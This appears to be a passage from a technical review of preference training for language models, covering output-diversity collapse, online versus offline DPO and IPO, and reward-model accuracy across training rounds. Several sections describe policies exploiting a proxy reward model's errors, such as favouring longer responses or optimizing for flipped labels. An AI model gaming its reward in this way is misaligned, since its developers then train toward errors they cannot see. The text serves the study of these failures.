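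Although the policy's solutions became less varied, its chance of finding at least one correct answer in 50 attempts stayed about the same. On grade-school problems that chance was around 97%, while single-attempt accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points over the rounds. Qin and colleagues take this to mean that training mostly re-ranked solutions the model could already write. Their labels came from an answer key, though, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a reward model's mistakes influence which solutions remain.

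In other experiments, gains run out or reverse. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains models to rewrite formal proofs, reports that most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds of preference optimization. Performance then levelled off or fell, which the paper attributes to a shortage of new kinds of improvement. In *R-Diverse* (2026), the average maths score of a model trained on problems it had generated fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. A version that penalised repeated problems and skills improved throughout and reached 52.6. The experiment used self-play without preference comparisons, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models.

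Much of the recent evidence concerns successive stages of training rather than repeated preference rounds. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of Olmo 3, an open model, on 15 tasks. It measures how much 16 sampled responses to the same prompt differ in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a share of the base model's diversity.

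| Stage | Reasoning version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example responses | −62 points | −38 points |
| DPO | −4 points | −23 points |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 points | −5 points |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

The reasoning version lost most of its diversity from imitating the outputs of two other models, before any DPO, so preference training was not the main cause. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning or DPO, kept 93% of their diversity on average. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), using a different measure, found that diversity declined at all three stages for the earlier OLMo 2, so the effect of reinforcement learning varies.

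Some of the lost diversity also consisted of wrong answers, which are worth losing. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from narrowing among correct answers. Narrowing made up 83% of the total loss on a test of following instructions but only 38% on a set of simple programming problems. A coverage measure that counted every discarded response as a loss would overstate the problem.

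The usual training statistics can fail to show the narrowing. The Olmo models kept a varied vocabulary while giving answers with increasingly similar meanings. In image generation, *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) found that diversity collapsed even though the policy's entropy stayed constant, because each update used only the kinds of image the old policy had sampled. KL divergence does not reliably show the narrowing either. *ReCo* (2026) compared two ways of training a small maths model with reinforcement learning and found KL values on a similar scale, although one method finished with four times the entropy of the other (0.164 against 0.041).

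### Deliberate diversity

These problems arise when judges see only the current policy's outputs. Developers can change this most simply by sampling from several models. Anthropic's researchers expected reinforcement learning to reduce the variety of their data, so for their 2022 assistant they collected comparisons from several model snapshots at once, spanning different rounds and points in training.

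Like any mixture, a set of snapshots limits the density ratio of each model in it. Snapshots can also provide contrasts that a single policy can't. If one snapshot always ends with an offer of further help and another never does, every pair of their responses will differ in that respect. But snapshots of one model share a history, and any behaviour that none of them produces will still be missing from the data.

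Qin and colleagues instead changed how pairs were chosen. They pooled solutions from all earlier rounds, removed extreme outliers, then picked solutions that differed as much as possible from those already chosen. Diversity held steady or rose over the rounds, with no loss of accuracy. Pooling alone didn't reliably help. Without the outlier filter, selecting for diversity could lower accuracy, and they suspect this was because it favoured bad solutions. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) also selects pairs for quality and diversity.

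*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) changes how the policy generates pairs. Half the pairs come from the current policy as usual. In each remaining pair, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference model, and the other from a version pulled back towards it. With β at 0.1, if training has made a word's odds 100 times higher than in the reference model, they are about 158 times higher in the first version and 63 times higher in the second. The difference is modest for each word but adds up over a whole response.

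In the second round of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method reached a reward of −9.80 at a KL divergence of 25, compared with −10.16 at 35 for ordinary sampling. It matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, although generating each pair took 50% more computation. Feng and colleagues then started both methods from a policy that had overfitted to old data. Ordinary sampling moved the policy quickly away from the reference model for shrinking gains in reward, while their method ended with a higher reward and a much lower KL divergence. A reward model replaced the human judges in these experiments, so the savings are in simulated labels. The method also explores only along the line between two existing models. If both almost never use an approach, the pushed and pulled versions will almost never use it either.

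An exploration bonus is meant to reach further. Xie and colleagues add one term to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss + α · Σ log π(y_ref|x)

Here y_ref is a response from the reference model, and α sets the size of the bonus. Lowering the loss now also means giving less probability to the reference model's typical responses, which leaves more for unfamiliar ones. This applies the principle of optimism, which is to treat an untested option as good until evidence shows otherwise. Trying the option either improves the policy or produces labels showing that the option is not good. Each pair compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference model, because taking both from the current policy can stop exploration.

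With this bonus, the number of comparisons needed depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover every policy under consideration, rather than on how well the original model covers good responses. In the example with two responses, that distribution gives each a probability of one half, so the density ratio is at most 2, however rare the better response was originally. The guarantee assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the new loss, which is hard to do.

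The practical evidence is limited. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with and without the bonus. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 29.4% with the bonus and 27.3% without it, and the scores on a second chat benchmark were 27.2 and 24.9. But they warn that changing the random seed can shift such win rates by 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be noise.

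Kim and colleagues propose the most thorough design. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, calculated in advance so that responses vary in every direction in feature space. Two rounds are then enough, with about d · R²/ε² comparisons in each, where d is the number of features. With ten features and the numbers from the earlier example, that is 25,000 comparisons per round, or 50,000 in total. This estimate leaves out constants and uses a slightly different measure of error. On-policy DPO needed only about 10,000 comparisons in that example, so the design would be wasteful there. But if the coverage number were a million instead of 1,000, on-policy DPO would need at least a million comparisons per round, while the design would still need 50,000 in total.

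Their experiments don't include this design, and it would be hard to apply to a language model because it requires known features and a calculation over all possible responses to every prompt. Judges might also have to compare responses that no sensible policy would produce. Its advantage is that the fixed half of the data doesn't depend on the policy, so a behaviour can't disappear from the comparisons just because an early reward model underrated it.

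## What comparisons of online and offline training show

Online training usually produces better policies than offline training. But in most studies comparing the two, a fixed reward model, fitted to old preference data, scored the policy's latest responses. These studies tested online sampling without fresh labels, so they don't show whether new feedback helps.

Recent papers still use "online" both for training that collects new preference labels and for training that doesn't. In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), online training means adding newly labelled pairs of the current model's responses to the dataset. The online method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) collects no new labels and uses the model's responses only to control the size of its updates.

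The main early comparison, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), used no fresh labels in its online runs. It labelled the online policy's responses with a proxy fitted to the same comparisons that the offline policy used. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) did the same. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed reward model for chat but checked maths answers against an answer key. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) had one trusted judge label both stored responses and the policy's own responses.

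In the table below, "fresh" labels are new labels from the experiment's trusted judge, not a proxy, on responses from the current policy or another recently trained policy.

| | Trains on stored responses | Trains on the policy's own latest responses |
|---|---|---|
| No fresh labels | Tang and colleagues: offline and shuffled runs; Swamy and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues: offline DPO; Sun and colleagues: other models' responses | Tang and colleagues: online runs; Swamy and colleagues: online DPO; Zhang and colleagues: iterative DPO; Song and colleagues: hybrid method; Lanchantin and colleagues: chat |
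| Fresh labels | Tang and colleagues: data from a strong policy | Lanchantin and colleagues: maths; Sun and colleagues: the policy's own responses |

### Tang and colleagues' experiment

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, adapted Gao and colleagues' gold-reward method.

1. They took four public sets of human comparisons: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.
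2. They trained a gold model with 11 billion parameters on the human labels and had it relabel every pair. This model reads both responses together and predicts which one people would prefer.
3. For offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from the relabelled pairs.
4. For online training, they first fitted a proxy of the same size to those pairs. The policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, the proxy chose one, and the policy trained on the result.
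5. At many points in training, they measured the policy's KL divergence from its starting point and its win rate against a fixed opponent, with the gold model as judge. The opponent was a policy trained online against the gold model itself.

Both methods used the same loss, known as IPO:

loss = (log[π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, this loss is lowest when training has multiplied the preferred response's odds against the other by e⁵, or about 148. (The paper's main text prints the last term as β/2, but the version in its appendix implies 1/(2β), which fits its statement that a larger β means stronger regularization.)

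In both kinds of training, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Offline training had the advantage of more tuning, since Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for it but only one configuration for online training.

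This result is puzzling. In most reinforcement learning, an agent that acts online receives the true reward for its actions. Here the online policy received only scores from a proxy that was trained on exactly the same data as the offline policy.

### Looking for the cause

Tang and colleagues tested whether the online policy benefits from seeing more varied responses. They saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on the saved data. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, apart from small numerical differences between computers. They then shuffled the pairs so that the new policy saw the same data in random order.

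Shuffling the data removed most of its advantage over the original offline data. On three datasets, the shuffled data was hardly better, but on Chat Arena its results were much closer to those of online training. Light shuffling made no difference, and performance dropped only with heavier shuffling.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the stored responses were too poor to learn from. The researchers trained the offline learner on new pairs written by the final online policies and labelled by the gold model. Although the responses were good and the labels trustworthy, the learner's win rate was only slightly above that of the starting policy. Pairs worked better if at least one response came from the starting policy. A policy seems to learn little from a preference label on two responses it would almost never write. Tang and colleagues didn't refit the proxy to the new labels, so this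 test doesn't show whether the labels would have improved a reward model.

Offline training's weaker results don't seem to come from ranking responses poorly. A policy trained with IPO, like one trained with DPO, is also a reward model, so it can rank pairs of responses. The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly. The online policies were correct on only about 50%, no better than guessing, but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

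A policy can learn to rank a pair correctly without becoming more likely to write the better response. For example, it could make the better response ten times less likely and the worse one a hundred times less likely. Tang and colleagues found that the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely during training, with the largest drop in the offline runs.

Two further experiments supported the coverage explanation more. When Tang and colleagues used a simpler loss, which only raises the probability of the preferred response, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training over the range of KL divergence that the runs reached. They also tried policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, the gap between shuffled and online training shrank as the policy grew, while the gap for ordinary offline data shrank more slowly. The larger policies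 were also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so size may not be the only reason.

The paper concludes that coverage alone can't convincingly explain the online advantage. That conclusion is fair for small policies trained with IPO on three of the datasets. For Chat Arena, for the simpler loss, and for the larger policies, having the right data seems to explain much more of the advantage.

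### The proxy got worse as the policy moved

Tang and colleagues tested how well the proxy generalized by checking how often it agreed with the gold model on pairs of responses that the online policy wrote at ten points in training. Its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the proxy's training data. They suggest that this partly explains why the win rate eventually dropped.

The evidence is fairly rough. Each point on the curves used 64 pairs, so an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Each curve also comes from a single run. The later pairs may have been harder to judge, which would lower accuracy even without a coverage problem.

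Nothing in the online runs could have reversed the decline in the proxy reward's accuracy, because the proxy never changed and no trusted judge labelled the new responses. The online policies did better even as that accuracy fell, so their advantage can't show that new feedback repaired the reward.

Showing that would require the refitting test described earlier, with extra labels on old responses as a control. Anthropic's test with equal-sized datasets comes closer to this.

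### Does the shuffling test refute the coverage explanation?

Song and colleagues attribute the online advantage to coverage. In their theory, DPO needs data that cover every possible policy, while online training needs to cover only policies near the starting point. Tang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because training on shuffled data that contain everything the online policy wrote still doesn't produce an equally good policy.

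But the experiment tests a different claim, that varied data are enough. The shuffled data are a mixture of responses from the online run's policies, so they cover those policies well. If covering a good policy were enough for offline training, the shuffled data should have worked.

According to Song and colleagues' theory, the online run's 128,000 pairs (4,000 batches of 32) aren't enough, because they leave out almost every response a language model could write. The offline loss lets probability drift to those missing responses, as in the earlier example with responses A, B and C. In an online run, if the policy starts writing a strange response, that response soon appears in the training pairs, where the proxy may give it a low score.

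The shuffling result is therefore compatible with the theory but doesn't confirm it. Song and colleagues prove that IPO, like DPO, can fail without global coverage. However, their positive result covers training against a separate reward model with an explicit KL penalty, and Tang and colleagues' online method works differently. A more direct test would be to train on the shuffled pairs while penalising the policy, as measured on its own outputs, for moving too far from the starting model. If that closed the gap, it would strongly support Song and colleagues' explanation.

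### Online samples without any labels

Song and colleagues tried this kind of penalty with ordinary offline data. Their hybrid method, HyPO, minimizes

loss = DPO loss on stored comparisons + λ × KL divergence from the reference model

The method estimates the KL divergence from the policy's own responses, and λ sets the strength of this extra penalty. Nobody labels these responses and no reward model scores them, so they add no information about preferences. Any improvement over DPO must therefore come from controlling what the policy writes.

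| Task and model | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1.4B | Win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| | KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| | KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat, Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| | MT-Bench | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The summarization results are averages over three runs, with GPT-4 as judge. The gain is clearer for the larger model, since the smaller one's win rate varied by about 2.5 points between runs. The original Llama model scored 8.10 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, so HyPO avoided most of the drop that DPO caused but didn't improve on the original. In another experiment, Song and colleagues made five passes through the summarization data instead of one, and HyPO again kept the policy closer to the reference model.

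These results support the idea that offline training suffers because it lacks control over the policy's own outputs. But HyPO still had a lower win rate on summaries than PPO, which, unlike HyPO, uses a reward model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may therefore not explain all of the advantage of online training, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

### What a separate reward model contributes

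Swamy and colleagues looked for this missing part. They prove that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions, and training finds the exact optimum, online and offline training produce the same policy. A reward model can't contain more information about preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any.

In practice, they still found an online advantage. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts with online and offline DPO, starting both from the same model. For each online prompt, the policy wrote 25 summaries, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the training pair. GPT-4o judged the final summaries. The online win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the comparisons.

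Adding an online stage also improved a finished offline policy, with no further human feedback. A second pass through the offline data did not work as well. Nearly tripling the number of online prompts barely helped, so the online stage's advantage didn't seem to come from having more training examples.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training then finds a policy that follows it. In offline training, the policy has to learn to write good summaries directly from the comparisons.

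They tested this by making judging a summary and writing one closer in difficulty. When the task was to write two-word summaries, online training helped by about one point at most. It didn't help when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary matches the words of a human-written one.

These tests don't rule out the coverage explanation, however. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, only 2.5 billion two-token responses are possible, so two-word summaries are far easier to cover as well as easier to write. ROUGE-L depends on a reference summary that the reward model isn't given, so the reward model may have learned too little from the comparisons to guide online training. A coverage explanation that assumes a reasonably good proxy would therefore also predict no online advantage in the ROUGE-L test.

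Zhang and colleagues separated the reward model's contribution from that of online sampling more directly. Their method, DP3O, never samples from the policy during training. It fits a reward model to a set of comparisons, then trains a policy on the same comparisons, using both the original labels and the reward model's predicted probabilities. The policy learns to be less certain about a pair if the reward model gives the preferred response a 60% chance of winning than if it gives it a 95% chance.

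With Pythia 2.8B, Anthropic's assistant data and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the average win rates were 63.3% for offline DPO, 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for three rounds of iterative DPO. Without any new responses, DP3O achieved about half of iterative DPO's gain over offline DPO in win rate, and about a third in gold reward. The remaining gap could well come from online sampling, and the paper understates it by describing DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO.

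Zhang and colleagues also flipped some of the labels used to train the reward model. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still won more comparisons than offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO won 37.6% of comparisons, while iterative DPO won 19.3% after one round, 12.8% after two and 11.3% after three. The iterative policy's gold reward ended 1.5 points below that of the starting model. When the reward model is bad enough, training on the policy's own responses optimizes the policy more effectively for the reward model's errors.

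### When the policy's own responses don't help

Sun and colleagues did give fresh labels to the policy's responses, and the results depended heavily on the model being trained. They used PairRM, a small model that compares responses, to relabel pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses, and to label pairs from the policy itself. They treated PairRM's labels as the true preferences. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

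| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| One round of other models' responses | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| One round of its own responses | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Two rounds of other models' responses | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Other models' responses, then its own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama 3, which had already been through preference training, gained most from training on its own responses. Zephyr did better when it trained on other models' responses first and its own afterwards. Phi-2 got worse by less than two points whenever it trained on its own responses, whether it started from the original model or had already done one round of training on stored data.

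Sun and colleagues think a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones close to what it can already write. This fits the batch-size threshold in Kim and colleagues' theory. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) also notes that online preference training alone can't find good behaviours that the policy rarely produces.

This experiment still doesn't show whether fresh labels repair a reward model. PairRM was both the judge and the standard for correct preferences, so within the experiment it had no errors to repair. The same is true of Lanchantin and colleagues' maths training, which used an answer key to determine what was correct.

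### How often to refresh the generator

Fully online training updates the generator after every training step, which is slow because training and generation have to wait for each other. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested how much of the advantage remains if the generator is updated less often. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and copied the latest policy to the generator every 1, 5, 10 or 100 steps, or never.

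| Generator refreshed | Maths (Math500) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Never | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Every 5 steps | Not tested | 58.5% |
| Every step | 58.7% | 62.8% |

The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so most differences among the refreshed runs are too small to matter. Updating the generator every ten steps gave nearly all of the benefit on both tasks. Updating it every hundred steps was enough for maths but too unstable for chat with the settings used. The chat experiment had only 1,000 prompts and went through them all in 32 steps, so a hundred steps would have meant about three passes with an unchanged generator.

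The chat results are cleaner evidence about online sampling, because the same fixed reward model labelled the responses in every run. In the maths runs, refreshing the generator also added new answers marked against the answer key, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of online sampling and fresh labels.

Later work on large-scale training also finds that the generator can lag behind the model being trained without much loss. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports negligible loss from using an earlier policy's responses, as long as training corrects for the difference in probabilities. *GAC* (2026) studies GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Staleness measures how far the generator lags. Without correction, performance deteriorated at a staleness of 16 and training collapsed at 32. With the paper's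 correction, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning tests at a staleness of 16, compared with 53.8% for fully online training. Other methods for stale data scored 4 to 5 points lower.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that a strict limit on staleness can force either generation or training to wait, while a looser limit lets them overlap more but makes the data older.

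It would make more sense to refresh the generator after a certain amount of change in the policy than after a fixed number of steps, because policies in different systems change at different speeds. If each step multiplies a response's odds by 1.02, the odds are about 1.2 times their original value after 10 steps and 7 times after 100. If each step multiplies them by 1.1, they are about 2.6 times their original value after 10 steps and nearly 14,000 times after 100.

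Refreshing the generator also doesn't correct the reward model. In the chat runs, Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses generally got longer because the fixed reward model tended to score longer responses higher. They adjusted for length when choosing which version of the policy to keep, but the fully online chat policy's Math500 score still fell from 47.4% before training to 35.0%.

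## Reward model accuracy across rounds in practice

In late 2024, the reward models behind Meta's social chatbots ranked each new batch of comparisons only slightly better than chance until Meta added that batch to their training data. This is unusually direct evidence that a reward model can become less accurate as its policy changes, and it uses fresh human labels, which most comparisons of online and offline training lack. But the prompts, the labelling questions and the product changed too. Two older records, from Anthropic's 2022 assistant and from Llama 2, help show how much of a drop in accuracy can come from something other than the policy.

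### Anthropic's three generators

Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness comparisons from three kinds of generator, then tested their final reward model on held-out pairs from each.

| Generator | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base: a model before any preference training | 44,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling: the same model, with an early reward model picking its best response (usually out of 16) | 52,000 | 70% |
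| Online: policies from reinforcement learning, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

The final reward model was trained on comparisons from all three generators, so these figures don't measure its accuracy on outputs from a new generator. Accuracy on the online pairs may have been lower because there were fewer of them to train on. The amount of data can't explain the drop from 74% to 70%, though, since the rejection-sampling set was larger than the base set.

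Bai and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to better responses being harder to tell apart. A modest narrowing of the gap in true reward between responses would be enough to explain it. If every pair had the same gap, reducing it from 1.05 to 0.71 points would lower a perfect reward model's accuracy from 74% to 67%.

A better test of fresh comparisons is to train on them and see whether the policy improves. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to earlier ones, but training the online policies also involved about 20% more comparisons and better settings. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on an equal-sized mix, with about 15,000 comparisons from each generator. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained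 against the mixed-data reward model.

This rules out the amount of data and the training settings as explanations, but the labellers had probably improved by the time they judged the later responses, which could also explain the gain. The conversations differed too, because each policy trained partly on prompts from its own set of comparisons. The mix also had three generators where the base set had one, so the gain could come from variety rather than from recent responses. Having the later crowdworkers label another batch of base responses would have shown how much of the gain came from the labellers.

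The same team also broke down its reward model's overestimate of how much people would like the later policies by comparing four measures, all converted to Elo, the chess rating scale. One point of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

1. The reward model's average score for each policy's responses to held-out prompts.
2. Its average score for the policy's responses in the conversations that crowdworkers had judged.
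3. A rating based on which response the reward model would have chosen at each turn of those conversations.
4. A rating based on which response the crowdworkers chose.

The gap between measures 1 and 2 came from the mismatch in conversations described earlier. Measures 2 and 3 gave similar results, so the reward model wasn't simply exaggerating differences that it ranked correctly. Measures 3 and 4 use the same pairs of responses, so the gap between them is real disagreement between the reward model and people. A coverage failure could explain only this last gap. Bai and colleagues plot the four measures but don't give a percentage for each gap.

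In another experiment, they split their earlier comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. The reward models gave the policy similar scores for about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. Both halves came from the same generators, so both reward models had the same gaps in coverage and could make the same mistakes. The difference between their scores therefore probably understates the error.

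A reward model can remain useful when the generator changes. In this project, almost all the comparisons involved models with 52 billion parameters, yet the reward models also improved policies more than fifty times smaller. Those runs were less stable, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar text. This change was probably easier for the reward models to handle than the usual one, since small models make cruder mistakes.

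### Near-ties in the Llama 2 data

Even a reward model that scored responses perfectly would agree with the judge less often on near-ties, which are pairs of responses that are about equally good. A growing share of near-ties can therefore lower accuracy from round to round without the reward model getting any worse.

Near-ties became more common in Meta's data for Llama 2. Annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and the batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last. Annotators also rated how much better the preferred response was. The share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. The table shows how much this affects the accuracy of each of Meta's two reward models, tested on its own kind of comparison.

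| Annotators' rating | Helpfulness accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

If the four ratings were equally common in an early batch, the helpfulness reward model would be right on 66% of pairs. If the shares in a later batch were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from the strongest rating to the weakest, the same model would be right on 62%.

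Anthropic's figures are less exposed to this problem because Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest preference rating. Reward model accuracy still fell by seven points between the base and online pairs, and a milder form of the problem could remain in the pairs they kept.

Near-ties can also be a sign of lost coverage. Two responses may be equally good because the policy has improved, or nearly identical because its outputs have become less varied. Meta tried to limit this loss of variety by drawing the two responses from different model variants and varying the sampling temperature.

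Meta said it collected new comparisons each week because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it isn't trained on responses from the latest policy. It cited earlier research for this and reported no such drop of its own. But it tested an outside reward model, from the Open Assistant project, which ranked 67.7% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons correctly and 53.8% of Meta's.

About 9 points of that 14-point gap may come from Meta's comparisons being harder or noisier. Meta's own helpfulness reward model had trained on both Meta's comparisons and public datasets, yet it scored 63.2% on Meta's comparisons and 72.0% on Anthropic's. That leaves about 5 points for everything unfamiliar, including the responses, the prompts and the labelling rules. This split is rough, because the two reward models also differ in size and design.

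Meta also checked for overoptimization by scoring its policies with a more general reward model trained on varied public data. It saw no divergence and suggested that the regular updates might be helping, but it had no run without updates for comparison.

### The matrix from Meta's social chatbots

Nie and colleagues published much more detailed figures. Each time they added a batch of comparisons to their training set, they trained a new 70-billion-parameter reward model, and they tested every model on every batch. In static comparisons, annotators read a finished conversation and judged alternative final replies. In interactive comparisons, they chatted with the model and judged its replies turn by turn. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on static comparisons, then on interactive ones.

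| Reward model's latest training batch (2024) | September test | October test | November test | December test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

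Each row is one reward model, trained on the batch named at the left and all earlier ones. Each column is one set of test comparisons. Cells on the diagonal show the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from the newest batch it trained on. Cells above the diagonal show its accuracy on later batches, and cells below show whether training on newer batches has reduced its accuracy on earlier ones.

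Comparing accuracies along a row can mislead because the test set changes. The September reward model's accuracy fell from 72.5% on its own static batch to 57.2% on October's, but that might just be because the responses in October's pairs were closer in quality.

Comparing scores within a column avoids this problem, because the test pairs and their labels stay the same. On the November static test, the September reward model scored 55.8%. Adding the October batch left accuracy almost unchanged at 55.7%, but adding the November batch raised it to 72.5%. The reward model seems to have learned something from the November comparisons that it could not learn from the earlier ones. Near-ties can't explain the jump, because all three models were tested on the same near-ties. A general shortage of data doesn't explain it either, unless the November batch was far larger than October's.

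The other columns are similar. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on its static test by 12 to 17 points and on its interactive test by 12 to 14. On later batches they had not yet trained on, the reward models averaged 57% on static tests and 52% on interactive ones. Nie and colleagues suggest that interactive accuracy was lower because live conversations either shift more between batches or are harder to judge. Difficulty can't fully explain the lower accuracy, because the reward models reached 63% to 67% on the same interactive tests after training on the corresponding batch.

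This is the best evidence so far that a reward model's failure can go unnoticed. A developer who tested the September reward model only on September's held-out comparisons would have seen 72.5% accuracy on static chats, with no sign that the model would do barely better than guessing a month later. Developers can therefore also use such a matrix to monitor for this kind of failure.

Training on newer data did little to reduce accuracy on older data. The December reward model scored 74.2% on September's static comparisons, slightly higher than the September reward model. If the labelling standard had reversed between batches, accuracy on the older batches should have fallen, unless the reward model could predict from the conversation which standard applied.

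### What else changed between batches

A reward model trained on a new batch learns about more than the new generator. Changes to the labelling questions may account for some of the gain. Nie and colleagues credit consistent guidelines for the good accuracy on old batches, but they did revise some of the questions. The product also changed between versions. Version 9 of the chatbot introduced image generation on request, and version 10 could generate images without being asked.

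In a chat product, prompts include the model's earlier replies, so deploying a new model also changes the prompts. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest deployed model and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. In a user test, the policy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth (how much active users engage) and 1.6% higher engagement breadth (how regularly users engage at all) than the other. The experiment varied the prompts and used no new comparisons, so some of the benefit of a new round may not come from the reward model.

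The word "generator" is imprecise here, because the responses came either from a pool of policies or from prompts that told a model to rewrite a reply. If annotators usually preferred the rewritten replies, and each batch used a different rewriting prompt, a reward model could gain a lot of accuracy by learning to recognise that batch's style. The change in style would be a real change in the responses, but it would be little evidence of how the policy had drifted.

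In the matrix, the September reward model's accuracy dropped immediately and then stayed level, at 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three static batches. This fits poorly with gradual drift, because accuracy should have fallen with each batch if the responses were moving steadily away from September's. Either each batch differed abruptly from the last, or each had peculiarities of its own. But the November reward model did better on December's static batch than its predecessors had, so the November and December batches had something in common.

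The gains of 12 to 17 points in the matrix are also surprisingly large. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample of user traffic, then trained reward models on part of the sample and tested them on the rest. For reward models that scored each response separately, as those in the matrix did, this training raised accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2% when the test used one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Reward models that read both responses together gained slightly more, reaching at most 61.5% on the first test and 72.9% on the second. Training on comparisons from the same source added less than six points in every case, far less than in the matrix. The sample may have been small, but the contrast is a reason for caution about what the reward models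 in the matrix learned from each batch.

The experiment gives another measure of how much noisy labels matter. Without retraining, both kinds of reward model scored about eight points higher on the pairs with unanimous labels than on the full test set.

Overall accuracy is less informative than it looks. Nie and colleagues report that accuracy on all the static data up to December rose from 65.2% for the September reward model to 74.6% for the December one. Much of that rise was inevitable, because the December model had trained on every batch in the test, while the September model had not trained on three of them. Meta's learning curves for Llama 2 may have the same problem, since its test sets combined held-out comparisons from every weekly batch.

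No comparison in the three records changes only the generator. The table lists what each one holds fixed.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: one reward model on three test sets | Reward model | Closeness of pairs, labellers, conversations |
| Anthropic: base comparisons against an equal-sized mix | Amount of data, training settings | Labellers, conversations, number of generators |
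| Anthropic: reward model's choices against crowdworkers' | Conversations and responses | Who judges |
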